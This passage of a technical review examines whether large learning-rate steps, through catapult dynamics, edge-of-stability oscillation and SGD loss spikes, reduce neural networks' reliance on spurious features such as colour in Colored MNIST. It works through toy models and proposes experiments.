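f = (v·u)/√n  and  L = f²/2

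One step of gradient descent changes the two sets of weights to

u − (ηf/√n) v  and  v − (ηf/√n) u

Let κ be the squared length of the gradient of f with respect to all the weights, which here is (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. When the loss is zero, κ equals the largest curvature of the loss. Multiplying out the new weights gives the new output and the new curvature:

f_(t+1) = f_t (1 − ηκ_t + η²f_t²/n)

κ_(t+1) = κ_t + (ηf_t²/n)(ηκ_t − 4)

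These equations are exact. In an extremely wide network, the terms divided by n vanish, κ stays constant, and each step multiplies the output by 1 − ηκ. The output shrinks if ηκ is below 2 and otherwise grows without limit. At finite width, the growth stops because it lowers κ. Once f² is comparable to n, the second equation gives a significant decrease in κ as long as ηκ is below 4. When ηκ has dropped below 2, the output can shrink again.

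For example, take n = 100, κ = 1, f = 1 and a learning rate of η = 3, which lies between the two limits of 2 and 4:

| Step | Output (f) | Loss | Curvature (κ) | ηκ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −1.91 | 1.82 | 0.97 | 2.91 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 4.56 | 0.85 | 2.55 |
| 3 | −2.21 | 2.44 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| 4 | −0.17 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The loss rises ninefold in two steps and then falls sharply, and two updates account for more than four fifths of the fall in curvature. Afterwards the output shrinks by about a fifth per step, and κ settles near 0.06. From the same start at η = 0.1, the output shrinks smoothly by about a tenth per step, and κ ends near 0.98. Both runs fit the example, but they end at very different weights no matter how long the slower one continues. The idealised calculation with very small steps cannot produce this difference, because the learning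 rate enters that calculation only through ηt.

Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same phases in deep networks with ReLU units. Training stayed stable up to a learning rate of about 12/κ, with κ measured at the start, and a Wide ResNet's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest at learning rates between the predicted limits. The theory does not depend on noise from batches. It predicts that a catapult takes a number of steps proportional to log n, which in practice means roughly the first hundred steps of training. An effect confined to this period would fit Barsbey and colleagues' finding that a thousand steps at a high learning rate are enough on CIFAR-10, but it would not explain resets that recur later.

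### What the catapult model leaves out

The model has no core or spurious feature. With one example and a label of zero, the network can only learn to make its output smaller, and the catapult shrinks the weights as a whole. The catapult would be relevant to colour and shape only if it shrank one part of a network more than another.

A high learning rate can act selectively against one feature if the parts of the model that use each feature have different curvatures. Suppose two separate copies of the model stand for the two features, with κ = 1 for colour and κ = 0.3 for shape, and all other numbers as in the table. At η = 3, the colour copy goes through the catapult and its curvature ends at 0.06. The shape copy has ηκ = 0.9, so it never overshoots, and its curvature falls only to 0.20. The colour copy, which started more than three times as sensitive to its weights as the shape copy, ends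 up less than a third as sensitive. The high learning rate would act selectively against colour only because colour was assumed to have the higher curvature.

The loss function is a second gap. Lewkowycz and colleagues use squared error in both their theory and their experiments. Its gradient with respect to the output is proportional to the error, so each overshoot causes a larger correction. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the margin can't exceed 1 in size. The curvature also depends on the network's confidence through the factor ψ(1 − ψ), where ψ is the probability the network gives one label. This factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided and only 0.024 when ψ is 0.975.

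In the toy model of the last layer, the curvature along the colour direction is 200 × 0.25 = 50 at the start and about 4.9 at the balance margin. Training becomes unstable along this direction when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, which is 0.04 at the start and about 0.41 at the balance margin. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore overshoots on the first step, but not once the margin has returned to its balance value. Very confident errors lie on an almost straight part of the cross-entropy loss, where the gradient is large and the curvature is small. Catapults arise from high curvature, so they are a different mechanism from confident errors, although one can lead to the other.

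### Whether spurious features lie along curved directions

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024) offer the best evidence that curvature and misleading features are connected. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded how each training image's loss changed at every step. The images with the largest changes formed pairs of small groups that share a prominent feature but have different labels. One pair is aeroplanes and other objects, all against a blue sky, and another is cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights.

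They call such features opposing signals, because a change that lowers the loss on one group raises it on the other. One step makes the network more likely to predict "plane" for every image with sky, and the next step makes it less likely. As training continued, these swings grew until the loss on the whole dataset spiked. Images in the groups they measured also had much larger gradients and much higher curvature than random training images.

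Growing swings are expected near the edge of stability. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues observed that the largest curvature in a network tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, the limit for stable steps at learning rate η, and then hovers there. A higher learning rate lowers this limit, so the curvature reaches it earlier.

Rosenfeld and Risteski tracked the feature itself by passing a plain block of sky colour through the network during training. The length of the block's internal representation first grew quickly, then shrank slowly while the predictions swung back and forth. They repeated this with a second network, VGG-11, at a normal learning rate and at a very small one. Both runs behaved alike until the normal-rate run reached the edge of stability, after which the representation of the opposing features shrank in that run but kept growing in the small-rate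 run. They suggest that oscillation reduces reliance on easily learned features that may not generalise.

This comparison is closer to the proposed reset than anything in the catapult model, because it follows a recognisable feature and changes only the learning rate. But the decline was gradual, over many oscillations, so it does not show that one update can undo a feature. In one case the feature returned for a while. The comparison also did not include a test on data where sky and label are unrelated, so a shorter representation of sky colour is only indirect evidence that the networks relied on it less.

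Colour in Colored MNIST resembles an opposing signal in two ways. It is prominent, since it fills every pixel of the digit, and it points to the right label for red zeros and to the wrong one for red sevens. But the two groups are very unequal in size, whereas the theory in Rosenfeld and Risteski's paper assumes opposing signals of equal strength. (The theory proves that curvature first falls and then rises, and leaves the later oscillation to simulations.)

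Under cross-entropy, the imbalance between groups affects the curvature of the loss. When a network has learned how often colour agrees with the label, the factor ψ(1 − ψ) equals ρ(1 − ρ), which is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 for ρ = 0.1 and 0.024 for ρ = 0.025. If the feature is equally prominent in each case, the loss in Colored MNIST is about a tenth as curved along the colour direction as it would be for an even split. A stronger spurious correlation would therefore require a higher learning rate to overshoot. This could be tested by measuring the learning rate at which unbiased accuracy starts to improve for several values of ρ. Growth in the features during training could offset part of the difference by raising the curvature.

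A direct test would take a network that has just learned colour, compute the direction of highest curvature, and move the weights a short way along it. The test would then measure how much this move changes the network's response to recolouring a digit and how much it changes the response to replacing the digit's shape. If the first change is much larger, large steps would mainly disturb the colour rule. Neither group reports such a measurement on a dataset with a known spurious feature.

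Rosenfeld and Risteski also found that, after the first few training steps, nearly all the curvature of their ResNet-18 was in its first convolutional layer. A colour detector could well be in that layer, because it needs only one pixel's red, green and blue values. An overshoot would then change the input to every later layer. The last-layer filters in Barsbey and colleagues' survival test could change from bias-dominant to class-dominant while their own weights hardly moved.

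If catapults help by moving the network to flatter regions of the loss, other methods that reach such regions should help too. Barsbey and colleagues report initial evidence that the wide minima found at high learning rates are associated with greater use of the core feature. But sharpness-aware training, which explicitly optimizes for flatness, nearly matched a high learning rate only on the MNIST-based datasets and fell far short on MNIST-CIFAR. Either the kind of flatness it finds is not enough on MNIST-CIFAR, or the two methods flatten the loss along different directions.

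### Loss spikes during SGD

The catapult model and most of the work on opposing signals concern full-batch training. With small batches, the loss often has many short spikes, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Catapults in SGD* that these are catapults too. They split the training loss into a part along the directions to which the network's outputs are most sensitive, and a remainder. During a spike, the first part rose sharply while the remainder kept falling almost steadily. The largest sensitivity, the counterpart of κ, dropped at each spike.

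They also calculated a critical learning rate for each batch, above which a step on that batch should overshoot. In three networks trained on a subset of CIFAR-10, the learning rate exceeded the critical rate in 95% to 97% of the steps at which the training loss rose. In another experiment, with one example per step, they set the learning rate above the critical rate of a single training example. The loss spiked only when the network trained on that example.

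A rare example can therefore set off a catapult. The critical rate depends on how strongly the output responds to changes in the weights, which is determined by the input and the current weights, not the label. The red sevens in Colored MNIST are also rare, but the network's misclassifying them does not by itself give them a lower critical rate than red zeros, so the experiment does not show that confident errors cause catapults.

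Zhu and colleagues then asked whether catapults improve the features a network learns. They took the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which shows which inputs the network is sensitive to, and averaged its outer product over the examples. They compared the resulting matrix with the same matrix for the true function. An alignment of 1 means that the network responds to the right combinations of inputs. On one artificial dataset, smaller batches gave more catapults, better alignment and a lower test loss:

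| Batch size | Test loss | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (full batch) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

When they reduced the learning rate from half the full-batch critical value to a fortieth of it, batch size made little difference. They attribute this to the absence of catapults, but ordinary batch noise would also explain it. A batch of 5 at the lower rate has the same noise scale as a batch of 100 at the higher rate, and the table shows little benefit at the higher rate even with a batch of 50.

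Their full-batch experiments avoid this confusion. They raised the learning rate several times during training, which produced several catapults without any batch noise, and both alignment and test performance improved as the catapults accumulated. Catapults did not help in this way when the target depended on every direction in the input. They seem to help by concentrating the network on a few relevant inputs.

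These results don't show that the network drops a spurious feature. The artificial targets include the product x₁x₂, which is essentially the XOR rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's task, but without the shortcut x₃. For real images the true function is unknown, so Zhu and colleagues used a state-of-the-art network in its place. On CelebA, that network might rely on spurious features, so better alignment with it could mean learning the same shortcuts. Adding x₃ to the artificial task and counting catapults would be a simple way to test whether the network drops a spurious feature.

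Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, work out mathematically when spikes occur. They use Lewkowycz and colleagues' two-layer model with one example per step. Example i has input s_i and comes up with probability p_i. While the output is small, drawing example i multiplies it by about 1 − ηκs_i². Some examples may therefore enlarge the output while others shrink it, and the average effect is

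G = Σ_i p_i ln|1 − ηκs_i²|

If G is positive, a large spike is almost certain in a wide network. If G is negative but at least one example enlarges the output, a run of unlucky draws can still produce a spike. The probability of such a spike falls only as a power of n/η, slowly enough for spikes to occur in large networks. Apart from exponentially unlikely events, a large spike is provably the only way for the curvature in this model to drop substantially.

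In one of their examples, with η = 0.3 and κ = 4/3, 60% of the draws have s = 1 and 40% have s = 3. A draw with s = 1 multiplies the output by 0.6, and a draw with s = 3 multiplies it by −2.6, which gives G = 0.08. Spikes are practically certain, even though full-batch training at the same learning rate would be stable. SGD can therefore catapult where full-batch gradient descent does not, which may help explain why *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* found no similar benefit from high learning rates with full batches.

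In this model, a small minority of examples almost never causes a large spike by itself, because the frequent examples shrink the output again between appearances of the rare ones. If the inputs with s = 3 made up only 2.5% of the draws, the same formula would give a G of −0.47 and an exponent of about 1.85 for the probability of a spike. For a network of 1,000 units, that probability would be around three in ten million, ignoring constant factors. However, all the examples in the model have the same label, so it doesn't include the conflict found in Colored MNIST, where the bias-aligned images would rebuild the colour rule between appearances of the rare images.

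In the model, spikes are also more likely when the same example comes up several times in a row. As an experiment, one could keep ρ unchanged but group the bias-conflicting images into a few consecutive batches instead of spreading them evenly. If occasional large disturbances undo the colour rule, this grouping should reduce reliance on colour at moderate learning rates. If only the total push from these images matters, grouping should make little difference, or even increase reliance on colour by leaving long periods without them.

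### Sparse features and threshold units

Large steps could also favour the core feature without any reset. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2023), by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, argues that high learning rates lead to representations with fewer active units. Its theory relies on a simplified linear network and a random process that approximates SGD. A network with fewer active units might be less able to represent both colour and shape, or to memorise exceptions.

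Barsbey and colleagues confirm that high learning rates produce sparser representations but doubt that sparsity causes the robustness. In their experiments, unbiased accuracy began to improve at learning rates too low to make the representations sparser. They conclude that sparsity is a later consequence of large steps.

Their Double MNIST results are also evidence against sparsity as the main cause of the change in robustness. They measure sparsity as the fraction of the last hidden layer's output that comes from its most active tenth of units. In ResNet50, sparsity varied only from 0.16 to 0.26 across learning rates, while accuracy varied by 54 points. In the fully connected network, sparsity varied more, from 0.24 to 0.41, but accuracy varied by only 3 points. The size of the change in sparsity is therefore a poor predictor of the change in robustness. These results don't rule out sparsity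 as the main cause, because an average over the whole layer could miss a change in a few important units.

Sparsity would not by itself favour shape over colour either, because a network that keeps only a few features could keep the wrong ones.

*Learning threshold neurons via the “edge of stability”* (2023) describes an effect in which large steps help a network learn something new. Each input is a list of d numbers. All of them contain noise, and one also contains a strong signal, whose sign is the label. To ignore the noise, a ReLU unit needs a negative additive constant, so that it fires only when its input exceeds a threshold. In a simplified model of a two-layer network, gradient descent learns such a threshold only if the learning rate exceeds

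8π/d²

For d = 200, this threshold is about 0.0006. Below it, the additive constant stays close to zero. Above it, the output weights oscillate, which drives the constant down. Simulations of the network showed the same sharp change. Every run covered the same total ηt, so a lack of training time in the slower runs does not explain the difference. The simulations used full-batch training with binary cross-entropy, so this effect of step size requires neither squared error nor batch noise.

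A threshold could help a unit detect shape by making it respond only when several strokes are present together. But thresholds cannot be the whole explanation, because Barsbey and colleagues removed all additive constants from their small convolutional network and its accuracy on Double MNIST still varied by more than 10 points across learning rates. Without these constants, units can form a threshold only indirectly, for instance by subtracting the output of other units. The ResNets have adjustable constants in their normalisation layers, so threshold units may contribute there.

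### Experiments on the large updates

Barsbey and colleagues' runs with Adam partly test whether single large updates are needed. If a weight's gradient has been steady at 1 and jumps to 100 for one step, the update becomes 100 times as large under plain SGD. Under Adam with the settings they used, it becomes only 3.3 times as large, and momentum spreads the rest of the jump's effect over the next twenty or so steps. ResNet18 still responded to the learning rate in much the same way under both optimizers. Single large updates therefore seem unnecessary, though a burst of moderately large ones might have the same effect.

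A more direct test would be to clip the updates in a run at η = 0.1, for example by capping their length at its typical value. If unbiased accuracy fell towards the level of a low-rate run, that would suggest the large updates contribute to the higher accuracy. But capping them also weakens the influence of the bias-conflicting images, which probably cause many of them. A second run should therefore spread the clipped part of each update over the following steps, so that the total update stays the same without any sudden large change. Good accuracy in only the second run would favour the confident-error explanation, and poor accuracy in both would favour overshooting.

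Rosenfeld and Risteski made a similar change to SGD for another purpose, moving any weight whose gradient exceeds a threshold by a fixed amount. They also added a form of momentum that reduces the newest gradient's contribution. On CIFAR-10, this matched Adam in deep ResNets, with only 10% to 25% of the weights having gradients above the threshold at each step. They didn't measure reliance on a spurious feature, but the same method would work on Colored MNIST.

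The opposite experiment would start from a network that relies on colour after training at η = 0.001. One copy would receive a single update at η = 0.1 on a batch with many red sevens, then continue training at the low rate. A second copy would receive an update of the same size in a random direction, and a third would train on the same red sevens in many small steps. If one large update can permanently undo the reliance, only the first copy should end with much higher unbiased accuracy. If the reliance returns within a few hundred steps, a single reset is not enough, and the number and timing of resets would matter.

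For the neuron in the reset plot, one could save the network just before the large update and repeat that update several times, leaving out a different part of the gradient each time. Leaving out the contribution of the bias-conflicting images would test the cause that Barsbey and colleagues presume, and leaving out the part along the direction of highest curvature would test the connection with catapults. Repeating this for a few hundred randomly chosen units, at both learning rates, would also show how common such resets are.
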